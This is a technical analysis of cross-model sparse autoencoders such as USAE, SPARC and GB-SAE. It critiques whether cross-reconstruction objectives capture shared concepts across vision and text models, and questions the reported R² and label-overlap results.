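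Each model's code also keeps its own activation strengths. The same photograph may activate latent 279 strongly when the code comes from DINOv2 and weakly when it comes from CLIP. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues considered merging the codes into one but decided against it, because models may need different strengths for accurate reconstruction and because separate strengths let researchers compare how strongly each model activates a latent.

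Crosscoders, an earlier method, do merge the codes. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a research note from the AI company Anthropic, introduced them as a variant of sparse autoencoders. A common use is model diffing, which means finding out what has changed between a model and a version of it with further training, for instance as a chat assistant. For that case, *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) gives the strength of a latent as

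f = max(0, e_base · h_base + e_chat · h_chat + b),

where h_base and h_chat are the two models' activations, e_base and e_chat are lists of weights that belong to this latent, and b is a constant. Each model's decoder then rebuilds that model's activation from the same strengths. One can also think of a crosscoder as an autoencoder for the two activations laid end to end. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), for example, a crosscoder takes 960 numbers from each of two versions of a small language model, joins them into a list of 1,920, and encodes that list with 30,720 latents.

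A crosscoder never has to predict one model's activation from another's, because it computes the code from every model's activation. Suppose that a latent has weights of zero for the source model and responds only to redness in the target. It can help rebuild the target's activation by adding a "red" direction, while adding nothing to the source's, even if the source contains no information about colour. In USAE, the source's encoder would have to find the redness in the source's own activation.

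Crosscoders have some tendency to find shared latents. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) point out in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* that a latent that reduces the error for both models lowers the loss more than a latent that helps only one model. To find latents specific to one model, researchers compare the lengths of each latent's decoder directions in the two models. A latent is specific to one model if that model's direction accounts for nearly all of the combined length, and shared if each direction accounts for about half. But to count as shared by this measure, a latent only has to help reconstruct both models' activations when the crosscoder has already read both.

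### The intended argument

If the code used in cross-reconstruction comes from the source model alone, everything it contains about the input has passed through that model. If the target model's decoder can rebuild the target's activation from this code, the code must carry content that the target can also use.

Two restrictions are meant to make this content show up in individual latents. First, the decoder can only add up fixed vectors in proportion to the latents' strengths, so it cannot recover a property that the code contains only in scrambled form. Second, only a few latents can be active at once. A latent for something that all the models represent lowers every error in the sum, while a latent for a peculiarity of the source model lowers only one. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* therefore describes training as selecting for concepts that are well represented in all the models. An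 autoencoder trained on one model will learn anything that helps to reconstruct that model, whether or not other models represent it.

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues make the stronger claim that the cross-reconstruction loss creates pressure toward "shared semantic understanding rather than mere statistical correlation". In their account, Global TopK is a hard constraint on which latents are active, and the loss is a soft constraint on what information those latents contain. With Global TopK alone, latent 279 could represent cats in DINOv2 and sofas in CLIP, as long as both models could rebuild their own activations. The cross-reconstruction loss requires DINOv2's strength for that latent to work with CLIP's decoder direction too. A photograph of a cat on a lawn would then produce an error, because CLIP's rebuilt activation would contain a sofa.

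This example depends on the cat being on a lawn. The argument as stated does not show whether the loss has the same effect when nearly every cat in the data is on a sofa.

The comparison with USAE also casts doubt on the claim. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues say that USAE's co-activation and accurate reconstruction leave open whether its latents are equivalent concepts or "merely correlated but distinct representations". But USAE already reconstructs every model from another model's code, so if that alone favoured meaning over correlation, USAE would have the same advantage. SPARC does this more thoroughly, since it covers every pair at every step and also trains the decoders on codes from other models. Its more conspicuous addition is Global TopK, which directly produces co-activation by making the models use the same latents on the same inputs.

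### GB-SAE and the objection about indices

Zhu and Luo (2026) argue in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* that USAE and SPARC align only the indices of the latents. The models share the label "latent 279", for example, but it refers to a separate direction in each model's space, mixed with that model's peculiarities. In their view, the concepts themselves are not shared, and nobody can reuse one model's concept in another.

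Their alternative, GB-SAE, has a single encoder for all models and a single set of shared decoder directions. Since the models' activations may differ in length, GB-SAE first multiplies each model's activations by a fixed table of random numbers. This gives every activation the same length, 768 in their experiments, and roughly preserves the distances between one model's activations for different inputs. Zhu and Luo chose this method because it doesn't bring different models' activations closer together, so any alignment would have to come from training.

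The common encoder turns each of these vectors into a code with 6,144 latents, at most 32 of them active. Each latent has a gate g, a number between 0 and 1 that is learned in training and is the same for all inputs and models. A fraction g of the latent's strength goes to the shared dictionary, the common set of decoder directions, and the remaining 1 − g goes to a private dictionary that belongs to one model. If a latent has strength 2 and its gate is 0.9, the shared dictionary receives 1.8 and the private one 0.2. The outputs of the two dictionaries are added to give the rebuilt vector.

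The loss has four terms, weighted as follows:

L = L_total + 0.5 L_shared + 1.3 L_align + 0.2 L_gate.

L_total is the error of the full reconstruction. L_shared is the error when only the shared dictionary contributes, and including it keeps the reconstruction from relying entirely on the private dictionaries. L_gate is the average of g(1 − g), which is largest at g = 0.5 and zero at g = 0 and g = 1, so minimizing it pushes each latent toward being wholly shared or wholly private.

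L_align compares two models' shared codes for the same input. Its main part is one minus the overlap between the codes. The overlap is the sum of the smaller strengths at each latent divided by the sum of the larger ones. If one model's code is (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the other's is (0.5, 0, 0.5), the smaller strengths add up to 0.5 and the larger ones to 1.5, so the overlap is one third. A smaller part of L_align penalises differences in strength at latents that are active in both codes.

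GB-SAE addresses the same problem as the cross-reconstruction methods and is usually compared with them, but its loss has no term for reconstructing one model's activation from another model's code. The argument that a code must carry content the other model can use therefore does not apply to it. Its alignment term rewards co-activation whether its source is a shared property or a confound.

The objection about indices also counts less against USAE and SPARC than Zhu and Luo suggest. Two models with layers of different widths cannot literally have the same decoder direction, and two features can stand for the same property without pointing the same way. GB-SAE obtains a common direction by placing both models in an artificial space, but translating that direction back into each model's own space gives a result that depends on the random numbers drawn before training.

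The shared dictionary also creates a conflict within the loss. If two models had the same shared code for an image, the dictionary would produce the same vector for both, but the random projections give no reason to expect the models' target vectors to match. Zhu and Luo's trials with different weights are consistent with this. More weight on alignment made the reconstructions worse, and more weight on the shared reconstruction made it harder to match the two models' representations of the same image.

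## Does the reconstruction objective reward more than correlation?

The claim that cross-reconstruction favours shared meaning is about what the loss rewards, so a calculation can settle part of it.

### What the best decoder predicts

Keep the source model and its encoder fixed, so that every input has a code z, and let y be the target model's activation for the same input. Many inputs may share a code. Write m(z) for the average target activation over all inputs whose code is z. For any decoder D, the average squared error splits into two parts:

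E‖y − D(z)‖² = E‖y − m(z)‖² + E‖m(z) − D(z)‖²,

where E stands for the average over inputs. There is no cross term, because among inputs with the same code the deviations of y from its own average cancel out. The decoder appears only in the second part, which vanishes if D(z) equals m(z). The best decoder therefore outputs the average target activation given the code. What remains is the target's variance among inputs that share a code, and no decoder can reduce it. If this remainder is 30 per cent of the target's total variance, the highest R² that the code allows is 0.7.

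A linear decoder may fall short of that, because it can only approximate m(z) with a weighted sum of fixed vectors. Almudévar and Ortega derive the same score from usable information by assuming that the predictors' errors are normally distributed with fixed variance. Widening the family of predictors can raise the score but not lower it. In all their comparisons of layers, unrestricted linear maps explained more variance than rotations with uniform scaling, which explained more than rotations alone.

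Training also adjusts the encoder. To lower the cross-reconstruction error, the encoder has to group inputs so that the target's activation varies little within each group. The formula has no term for why it varies little.

### The link to regression

Suppose the encoder and decoder are linear, the code is shorter than either activation, and all the code's entries may be non-zero. Minimising the cross-reconstruction error is then reduced-rank regression, a standard statistical problem. *Two-Manifold Problems* (2011) describes the aim of reduced-rank regression as estimating the average of one variable given another, which is m(z) in the derivation. To solve it, one fits an ordinary regression from the source's activation to the target's and keeps only the few directions in which the predictions vary most.

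CCA, the similarity score based on correlated weighted sums, starts from the same covariances but first rescales the target so that all its directions have equal variance. *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025), a tutorial for neuroscientists, points out that CCA doesn't try to predict one side from the other. This difference matters when the target's signals vary in size. For example, a target might have two independent signals, each related to a different signal in the source. One has a variance of 16 and a correlation of 0.5 with its counterpart, and the other has a variance of 1 and a correlation of 1. If the code has only one entry, reduced-rank regression picks the large signal, because that explains 0.25 × 16 = 4 units of variance instead of 1, while CCA picks the small signal because its correlation is higher.

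Apart from this weighting, the two methods are nearly the same. *A simple normative network approximates local non-Hebbian learning in the cortex* (2020) treats CCA as a special case of a general reduced-rank regression problem, and *Canonical Correlation Analysis as Reduced Rank Regression in High Dimensions* (2024) estimates it with an ordinary regression followed by a rescaling. Adding self-reconstruction changes only the regression's target. With one source, the target is in effect the two models' activations concatenated.

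In this linear case, training uses only the data's averages and covariances. Linear CKA, in Insulla and colleagues' formulation, uses the same covariances. Like the correlation between shape and colour, these covariances depend on the choice of inputs. The neuroscience tutorial illustrates this with a fixed linear link between two regions. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, a one-dimensional reduced-rank regression finds the strongest axis of the link. With other inputs, it can find a different axis even though the link is the same.

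Selecting the largest latents makes sparse autoencoders non-linear, so their codes can reflect more than covariances. The result about the conditional average still applies, since it holds for any code.

### A code for shape predicts colour

In another set of 1,000 images, shape and colour are slightly less confounded than in the earlier one. Half the objects are circles and half are squares; half are red and half are blue. Red circles and blue squares make up 95 per cent of the images, which gives a correlation of 0.9 between shape and colour. Model A's activation encodes only shape, and model B's encodes only colour, with the value 1 for red and 0 for blue. A's code therefore indicates to the decoder only whether the object is a circle. Of the 500 circles, 475 are red, so the best prediction of B's activation is 0.95 for a circle. For a square it is 0.05.

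| Image | Number | B's activation | Prediction from A's code | Squared error per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 475 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.0025 |
| Blue circle | 25 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.9025 |
| Red square | 25 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.9025 |
| Blue square | 475 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |

The errors add up to 47.5. Guessing the mean, 0.5, for every image would give 250, so R² is 1 − 47.5/250 = 0.81, the square of the correlation. A code for shape explains 81 per cent of the variance of a code for colour. (With the absolute errors of the USAE experiments, the best output is the median instead of the average. The decoder would then output exactly 1 for every circle and 0 for every square, as if the two properties were one.)

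If B is instead a model that detects circles but misjudges 5 per cent of the circles and 5 per cent of the squares at random, the counts in the table stay the same, with "judged to be a circle" in place of "red", and R² is again 0.81. The reconstruction loss is therefore the same whether B detects circles imperfectly or perfectly detects red, which is only correlated with being a circle.

A single latent can serve both models even though it means different things in each. Suppose latent 1 has activation 1 on circles when the code comes from A and on red objects when it comes from B, and each decoder adds 1 when the latent is active. Both self-reconstructions are then perfect, and the cross-reconstructions are wrong only on the 50 exceptions, giving each an R² of 0.80. Since neither model contains the other's property, no code could raise the cross-reconstruction R² above 0.81.

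Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues report whole-activation R² values from 0.41 to 0.56 for cross-reconstruction. These values average over everything in the activations, so they don't measure the quality of any one latent. But among these results, a confounded pair at 0.81 would look like a success.

However, the objective does reward the two properties differently. If A's activation also contained colour in a form that the encoder could read, a colour latent would raise R² from 0.81 to 1. Cross-reconstruction therefore favours the property that the target represents when the encoder can read it from the source, and the best available proxy otherwise. The gain over the proxy is smaller when the two properties are more strongly correlated. At the earlier correlation of 0.96, the proxy already reaches an R² of 0.92.

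### What the objective adds to co-activation

Cross-reconstruction requires more than two latents being active on the same inputs, most obviously that their strengths match too. This makes no difference for the on-off features in the table, so suppose instead that B's activation is 0 for blue, 1 for pale red and 3 for deep red, and that depth of colour is independent of shape. The R² from A's circle code falls from 0.81 to 0.54, while the co-activation stays at 95 per cent. A source latent that tracked the depth of red would score 1. However, a latent that only registered whether an object was red would score 0.67, which is below the confounded pair's 0.81 in the on-off case, even though this latent shares the property with B. Strengths may also be confounded. If the images showed fruit, and rounder fruit were riper and redder, a latent graded by roundness would also predict the depth of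 colour.

SPARC also trains prediction in both directions. A linear prediction between two single features has the same R² in both directions, so the circle and red latents score 0.81 each way. Almudévar and Ortega require both directions for a different reason. A network layer always has enough information to compute the next layer, but the next layer may have lost some of it, and the reverse prediction then fails. If A also has a size signal that is as large as its shape signal and unrelated to colour, A still predicts B with an R² of 0.81, but B predicts A with an R² of only 0.405. The lower R² shows that B lacks the size signal, but it doesn't show that shape and colour have been mixed up.

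The limit on the number of latents is meant to encourage latents for properties that both models represent. When properties are confounded, it can instead encourage a latent that blends them. Suppose that A contains shape and colour in equal amounts, B contains colour, and only one latent is available for both properties. Errors are in units of one property's variance. A pure colour latent leaves 0.19 of A's shape unexplained and nothing else. A latent with strength 1 for red circles, 0.5 for the exceptions and 0 for blue squares leaves 0.05 of A's shape, 0.05 of A's colour and 0.05 of B's colour, or 0.15 in total. The blend has the lower loss, although it represents neither property. A second latent could separate them, but it would lower the loss by only 0.15, so a latent for any property that lowered the loss by more would take priority.

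One code also has to predict several targets. If nine further models all represent colour, A's shape code predicts each of them with an R² of 0.81, so the average is no lower than with one target. Adding models doesn't add blue circles to the data. It can strengthen the incentive to separate shape from colour, but only if the source contains both and some of the targets represent the difference between them. How the models differ therefore matters more than how many there are.

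### Exact and partial agreement

The confounded pair would fail a test based on common information, a concept from information theory. Gács and Körner defined it in 1973 as the largest quantity that one can compute exactly from either of two variables alone. *Towards the Generalization of Multi-view Learning* (2025) states it as the entropy, or information content, of a variable C that is a deterministic function of each view. For shape and colour in the 1,000 images, C can only be a constant, so their common information is zero bits. A blue circle forces C to take the same value for "circle" as for "blue", and the other combinations extend this to every image.

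Their mutual information, which counts any statistical dependence, is about 0.71 bits out of a possible 1. *Gacs-Korner Common Information Variational Autoencoder* (2022) notes that mutual information cannot be clearly interpreted as a division into common and unique parts. Like mutual information, an R² of 0.81 gives partial credit for partial dependence.

*From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) describes the stricter measure as unable to detect sharing that is only probabilistic. If two models both detect circles and one of them makes random errors on 1 per cent of the images, their common information also drops to zero. Wyner's common information allows the shared variable to be related to each view probabilistically, so it counts what the noisy detector shares, but it also counts the confound. And if every circle is red, shape and colour have a full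 bit in common even by the stricter measure.

### When paired views reveal shared causes

Several theorems do guarantee that learning from paired views recovers what the views have in common. They belong to the study of identifiability, which asks when data determine the hidden factors that generated them. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, considered an image x = f(c, s) with two groups of factors. They call c the content and s the style. A second view x̃ = f(c, s̃) has exactly the same content but some changed style factors. An encoder g then learns by minimising

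E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x)).

The distance term makes the two views' encodings agree. The entropy H is highest when the encodings spread evenly over the available range, and it prevents the encoder from giving every image the same output.

The theorem assumes that f is smooth and reversible, that the factors are continuous, and that practically every combination of their values is possible. Each style factor must have some chance of changing between views. The encoder must output as many numbers as there are content factors, and training must reach the exact minimum with unlimited data. Under these conditions, the encoding is an invertible function of the content alone. The proof is by contradiction. If the encoding depended on style anywhere, some changes of style would alter it, so the encodings of the two views would sometimes differ and the distance term would be above its minimum.

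Style may depend on content, as colour depends on shape in the worked case. Exceptions to this dependence distinguish the two properties, because an encoding that followed the wrong one would differ between views on those few inputs. The theorem works with arbitrarily few exceptions because it assumes a perfect minimum, so its guarantee does not cover a real training run that stops at a small error.

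In a simulation with five content and five style factors, the learned encoding predicted content with an R² of 0.99 and style with an R² of 0.80 when style depended on content. When the factors were independent, the R² for style was 0.07. Both results are consistent with the theorem, since content can predict a style that depends on it. A high R² is therefore not proof that the encoding represents style. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2023) also warn against reading R² this way in *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability*.

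What counts as content depends on how the pairs are made. von Kügelgen and colleagues also trained encoders on rendered images of objects such as teapots and hares. When the second view was a large crop of the image, the encoding predicted the object's hue with an R² of 0.87. When they distorted the colours instead, the R² fell to 0.10, because the distortion broke any link between colour and shape. Cross-reconstruction usually gives two frozen models the same photograph, which leaves that link intact.

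In *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023) studied a setting closer to that of two different models. Each view has its own function f and its own private factors, as with a photograph and its caption. They proved that the shared content is still recoverable under otherwise similar assumptions. Yao and colleagues extended this to any number of views, each of which depends on only some of the factors. In their example of medical tests, an X-ray shows a broken bone and a blood sample shows an infection.

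One can treat the activations of A and B as two such views. If A depends on shape and size, and B on colour and size, the content is size alone. An encoding with room for one factor should settle on size, because only then would the two encodings agree on every image. Encodings of shape and colour would disagree on 5 per cent of images. One would want cross-reconstruction to behave this way, but the behaviour comes from requiring perfect agreement. The objective itself rewards only correlation. Yao and colleagues note that its distance term is equivalent to maximising the correlation between the encodings, as earlier methods did.

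The guarantee no longer holds if the encoding has spare capacity. Daunhawer and colleagues tested this with rendered images and generated descriptions. Object shape and position were always the same in an image and its description, while an object's colour depended on its position and matched the description only loosely. Small encodings captured shape and position, and larger ones also captured colour. They concluded that without a limit on capacity, this kind of training can encode any shared factor, even one whose effect "is confounded by noise or other factors".

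### What "up to a transformation" leaves open

All three theorems recover content only up to an unknown invertible function. For a single factor, such as size, the encoding may stretch the scale or reverse it. For several factors, it may also mix them. If the content is roundness and redness, both continuous, an encoding with their sum in one position and their difference in the other is as good as one that keeps them apart. The theorem guarantees that the encoding as a whole contains both factors, but not that any single position stands for roundness. At the objective's minimum, both models' encodings are mixed in the same way.

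Yao and colleagues show how additional views can break up such a mixture. If one pair of views shares factors 1, 2, 3 and 5, and another pair shares 1, 2, 3 and 4, one can also isolate the group 1, 2 and 3. Removing a known factor from a group is harder. Suppose one pair of models shares roundness and redness, and another pair shares only redness. One can then recover redness by itself, but their result for isolating roundness requires the two to be independent, which confounded features are not.

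### Sparse codes from frozen models

None of these theorems covers cross-reconstruction with a sparse autoencoder. Their losses compare encodings directly, whereas cross-reconstruction compares rebuilt activations and allows partial predictions. Self-reconstruction might replace the entropy term, since it also stops the code from discarding everything. Von Kügelgen and colleagues have a version of their theorem that uses an invertible encoder instead of the entropy term, but it still requires a fixed set of positions that agree exactly between views. SPARC is designed to let activation strengths at the same position differ between models.

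The size of SPARC's encoding doesn't fit the theorems either. They match the encoding's size to the number of shared factors, or find that number by an idealised optimisation, while SPARC's 8,192 latents far outnumber the 768 or 1,024 numbers in an activation. A sparse latent is also zero on most inputs, so it behaves more like a switch than like the continuous factors in the proofs. When Daunhawer and colleagues used discrete factors, a classifier could recover a description's phrasing from the text encoding with 48 to 80 per cent accuracy, even though the phrasing had no counterpart in the image.

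*From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) summarises a related result that is closer in form. The result recovers the individual factors up to their order, assuming linear mixing and allowing the set of observed factors to differ between observations. But the observations are unpaired, so it doesn't address prediction from one model to another.

A separate theory covers sparse linear codes of a single model. *Position* (2025), a paper on the consistency of features across training runs, reviews conditions under which the decoder directions are unique apart from their order and scale. One condition is that if k latents may be active at once, the spark must exceed 2k. The spark is the smallest number of directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that one of them is a weighted sum of the others. In the three-neuron layer of the first example,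 any four directions are dependent, so this guarantee would allow only one active latent, and the example had two. With 1,024 neurons and 64 active latents, the spark can be as high as 1,025, well above 128, but according to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it is poorly understood whether the learned directions meet the condition. The paper also argues that the nearly linear encoders in common use are too simple to compute the sparse codes to which the available theory applies.

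Other results deal with sparse autoencoders more directly. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that features are identifiable even when their number is unknown and exceeds the number of neurons, if each input contains few of them and some other conditions hold. The theorem recovers the smallest set of features that explains the activations. If every circle were red, one feature for red circles would explain a model's activations as well as separate features for red and for circles, so the smallest set would merge them. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds that standard training fully recovers the true features when the data are so sparse that almost every input contains at most one, but even a photograph of a red circle contains two.

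A theorem for cross-reconstruction would have to combine the paired-view theorems with the uniqueness results in *Position*, and both place conditions on the data. The paired-view theorems require practically every combination of factors to occur, and the uniqueness results require the features to combine in sufficiently diverse ways. If the images contain no blue circles, for example, a different loss or a larger autoencoder can't supply that missing combination.

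## What have experiments with cross-reconstruction found?

The published experiments used ordinary photographs, some with captions, without arranging for the varied combinations of properties that the theorems require. Researchers measured how well one model's code predicts another model's activations, and how often the models agree on when a latent is active.

### Predicting one model from another

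*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* trained an autoencoder with 6,144 shared latents, eight times the width of the widest layer, on the last-layer activations of DINOv2, SigLIP and ViT for the ImageNet training images. On the validation images, R² was positive for every combination of source and target model. It was highest when the source and target were the same model, at 0.77 for DINOv2, 0.61 for SigLIP and 0.59 for ViT. Autoencoders trained on a single model reached about 0.8 for DINOv2 and 0.7 for the others, so sharing the latents slightly reduced accuracy for each model. Without further training, the shared autoencoder had an R² for DINOv2 of 0.69 on photographs of textures and 0.75 on celebrity faces, while its R² for ViT dropped to about 0.45 on both.

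Zhu and Luo later trained both USAE and SPARC on these three vision models. In cross-reconstruction, one model's code explained 20% of the variance (R²) in another's activations with USAE and 41% with SPARC, averaged over pairs of models. The corresponding figures for self-reconstruction were 61% and 55%.

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues give the most detailed results. They compared SPARC with USAE and with a version of SPARC in which each model selects its own active latents. The table shows some of the pairs. The models in them include Swin, which classifies images, and E5 and GTE, which turn a piece of text into a single vector.

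| Source | Target | SPARC | SPARC without Global TopK | USAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP text | CLIP image | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| CLIP image | CLIP text | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| SigLIP text | SigLIP image | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| ViT | DINOv2 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| DINOv2 | ViT | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| DINOv2 | Swin | −1.63 | −13.69 | 0.07 |
| GTE | E5 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

A high R² between the two CLIP encoders is unsurprising, because they were trained to give matching outputs for an image and its caption. DINOv2 and ViT had no such training, so their R² values of 0.53 and 0.56 are more interesting. SPARC does not always perform best, though. In the run with three text models, all six cross-reconstructions were better without Global TopK. SPARC also failed on Swin in the run with three vision models, where even self-reconstruction had an R² of −1.57, much worse than always predicting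 the mean.

### The same score from every source

In the largest run, SPARC and USAE were each trained on ten models at once, five for images and five for text. When SPARC reconstructed E5's representations, R² was 0.72 from E5's own code, 0.61 to 0.68 from the codes of the other text models, and 0.32 to 0.40 from those of the image models. This order is expected, since people can caption the same photograph in different ways.

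USAE reconstructed E5's activations with an R² of 0.79 from every source, including the image models, and the ten values differ by only 0.004. With GTE as the target, all ten values are about 0.82, and with DINOv2 as the target, all are close to zero. Taken literally, the E5 results mean that DINOv2's code for a photograph predicts E5's activation for the caption as well as E5's own code does.

It seems more likely that USAE's decoder for E5 produces nearly the same vector for every input and gets a high score for this because of how R² is calculated. A constant output has an R² of at most zero if variation is measured from the mean of each position, but it can score much higher if variation is measured from a single mean over all positions. Suppose two captions have the activations (10, 1) and (10, −1), and the decoder always outputs (10, 0). The squared errors add up to 2. Measured from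 the mean of each position, which is also (10, 0), the total variation is 2, so R² is 0. Measured from the mean of all four numbers, which is 5, the total variation is 102, so R² is 0.98. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues explain that negative values are worse than predicting the mean, but this doesn't specify which mean they used. The activations plausibly have a large constant part, because the example captions they print begin with stock phrases such as "in this image we can see".

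A shuffled-pair baseline, which works like the permutation test for similarity scores, would help settle the matter. If the score for E5 stays near 0.79 when each caption is paired with the wrong image, the score doesn't reflect anything specific to the input. The baseline would also reveal a faulty formula, because a prediction unrelated to its target adds its own variation to the error, so a correctly calculated R² can't average above zero for shuffled pairs.

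If a constant vector really scores 0.79, and the same formula produced the SPARC values, then SPARC's 0.72 for reconstructing E5 from its own code is worse than a constant. That is hard to believe, because SPARC's trained decoder includes a constant term. The two methods' values may therefore come from different calculations. Until someone explains the 0.79, I would not draw conclusions from comparisons between SPARC and USAE for text targets.

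### The target's part in choosing the code

With Global TopK, the target's encoder helps choose the latents in the source's code. This is intended during training, but during scoring it leaks information from the target into the source's code.

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues describe only one rule for computing SPARC's codes, which sums over all models, and they give no separate rule for evaluation. So the cross-reconstruction scores with Global TopK include the leak, unless their implementation uses a different rule for scoring that the paper leaves out.

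An extreme case shows how much this could matter. Suppose the source's encoder outputs 1 for every latent, whatever the image, while the target's encoder outputs 1 for each property that is present and 0 for the rest. The two outputs sum to 2 for the properties that are present and 1 for all others, so Global TopK selects exactly the latents that the target would select (assuming k matches their number). The source's code is then 1 at those latents and 0 elsewhere, and the target's decoder can use it to perfectly rebuild an activation that depends only on which properties are present. Cross-reconstruction has an R² of 1, even though the source's encoder gives the same output for every image.

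Real encoders are more informative than this, but a choice of 64 latents out of 8,192 can carry more than 500 bits, far more than the 17 bits needed to pick out one of the 125,000 test images.

Without Global TopK, each model selects its own latents, so the scores are free of the leak. These scores are mostly lower for image models, but the leak may not explain the whole gap, because Global TopK also changes what the encoders learn and some of the improvement may be real. Recalculating R² on the trained SPARC network, with the source alone selecting the latents, would separate the two effects. If Zhu and Luo kept SPARC's selection rule, the leak may also have raised the 0.41 they found for it.

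Results from the text models show that prediction can work without any leak. When each model selected its own latents, R² between E5, GTE and a third text model, Qwen, ranged from 0.78 to 0.81, although it would be good to have the shuffled baseline for these values too.

### Co-firing and importance

USAE has no Global TopK, so its models don't have to activate the same latents. A latent's co-fire proportion is how often it is active in both of the other models' codes when it is active in one model's code. This was on average 0.27 for DINOv2, 0.33 for ViT and 0.34 for SigLIP. For roughly the hundred most important latents, it was between 0.5 and 0.8.

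Whether 0.3 is high depends on the chance level. For latents active on half of all image patches, the chance level is 0.25, so 0.3 would be unremarkable, but for latents active on 1 per cent of patches, it is only 0.0001.

More than 1,000 latents fired about equally often in all three models. Another group had a firing entropy near 0.6. A latent that fires equally often in two models and never in the third has an entropy of 0.63, so these latents probably fire mainly for two models. A few latents fired for only one model. DINOv2 had its own latents for converging perspective lines and tilted scenes, and SigLIP had one that responded both to star shapes and to the printed word "star".

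*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* also reports that the most important latents are the most universal. It measures importance by energy, the squared length of a latent's average contribution to the rebuilt activation. The correlation between a latent's energy and its number of co-fires was 0.63 over all latents, and 0.89 among those with at least 1,000 co-fires. But both energy and the number of co-fires grow with the firing rate. Energy does so because the average includes the inputs on which the latent is zero.

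A correlation between energy and co-fire counts would appear even if importance had nothing to do with universality, because both rise with how often a latent fires. For example, two latents could have equally long decoder directions and the same strength when active, but one fires on 20 per cent of patches and the other on 2 per cent. If half of each latent's firings are co-fires, the more frequent one has ten times as many co-fires and a hundred times the energy, though they are equally universal. The high co-fire proportions of the top hundred latents are better evidence, but these latents probably fire often, which raises the proportion expected by chance.

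The researchers also tested whether USAE finds the same features as autoencoders trained on a single model. They paired each decoder direction in USAE with one in the separate autoencoder to maximise the total cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a pair as a match if its similarity exceeded 0.5. By this measure, 23 per cent of directions matched for SigLIP, 26 per cent for DINOv2 and 38 per cent for ViT, compared with zero for random directions. Among the 1,000 latents with the most co-fires, the average similarity was 0.65 for DINOv2, 0.52 for ViT and 0.40 for SigLIP.

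*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* interprets the unmatched latents as a sign that joint training uncovers concepts that separate training may miss. These latents could also be artifacts of joint training or of the random initialization. Comparing two ordinary autoencoders trained on the same model from different initializations would show how many matches to expect when only the initialization differs.

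### The label-overlap score

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues went beyond co-activation to check whether a latent stands for the same concept in each model. They used the densely labelled part of Open Images, which has object labels for 1.9 million photographs. For each latent and each model, they took the 50 test images with the highest activation and counted how often each label appeared. To measure the overlap between two models, they compared the two counts for each label, then divided the sum of the smaller counts by the sum of the larger ones, a version of Jaccard similarity.

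Suppose one model's counts are 40 humans, 9 cats and 1 car, and the other's are 50 humans. The smaller counts in each category add up to 40 and the larger ones to 60, so the overlap is 40/60, or 0.67. The reported score averages this overlap over all latents and all pairs of models, where the models are DINOv2 and CLIP's image and text encoders.

The labels form a hierarchy, in which tigers and leopards are both carnivores and everything is an entity. The researchers repeated the calculation at several levels. At the top level all labels are the same, so the score compares only the number of labels in the two sets of images.

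| Training | Overlap of exact labels | Overlap with all labels treated as the same | Latents active in all three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global TopK and cross-reconstruction | 0.80 | 0.81 | 84% |
| Global TopK alone | 0.73 | 0.81 | 98% |
| Cross-reconstruction alone | 0.26 | 0.32 | 44% |
| Neither | 0.17 | 0.35 | 86% |

USAE scored 0.22 for exact labels. Using both Global TopK and cross-reconstruction raises the overlap by 0.64 compared with using neither. Global TopK alone raises it by 0.57, and adding cross-reconstruction afterwards raises it by another 0.07. Adding cross-reconstruction first raises it by 0.09. In either order, Global TopK accounts for at least 85 per cent of the gain.

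This result makes it harder to claim that cross-reconstruction produces the shared meaning. With Global TopK alone, the score is already 0.73, even though no term in the loss encourages a latent to mean the same thing in both models. Under that loss, a latent could stand for cats in DINOv2 and sofas in CLIP.

The score would not detect such a case. Suppose 49 of the cat latent's top 50 images show a cat on a sofa and one shows a cat elsewhere, while 49 of the sofa latent's top 50 show a cat on a sofa and one shows an empty sofa. The counts are then 50 cats and 49 sofas for one model and 49 cats and 50 sofas for the other, so the overlap is 98/100, or 0.98.

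Global TopK also raises the score by itself, because both models' top images must come from the images for which it selected the latent. If it selected a latent for only 60 test images, any two sets of 50 among them share at least 40, whatever either model represents. Most latents probably have more than 60 images (the average is somewhat under 1,000), but a single rule still chose all of them for both models.

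The column that treats all labels as the same is more favourable to cross-reconstruction. Merging labels cannot lower the overlap, so its values are a ceiling for the exact scores. With neither component, the exact overlap reaches 48 per cent of its ceiling. Cross-reconstruction alone raises this to 80 per cent, Global TopK alone to 91 per cent, and both together to 99 per cent. Much of Global TopK's gain in the raw score therefore comes from a higher ceiling, which does not depend on what the labels are.

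### Dead latents in the average

The ceiling is low partly because some latents are dead, meaning that they are never active for a given model. With cross-reconstruction alone, 45 per cent of latents were dead for CLIP's text encoder, 17 per cent for its image encoder and 2 per cent for DINOv2. A latent that is dead for one model of a pair and alive for the other has an overlap of zero. By the reported counts, this happened in 38 per cent of all comparisons, compared with 10 per cent when neither component was used.

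Global TopK almost eliminates these cases, but adding cross-reconstruction to it raised the share of latents that were dead for all three models from 1.6 to 15.6 per cent. The overlap for a latent that is dead for both models of a pair is zero divided by zero. The paper averages over "all latent dimensions" without specifying what value such a latent receives.

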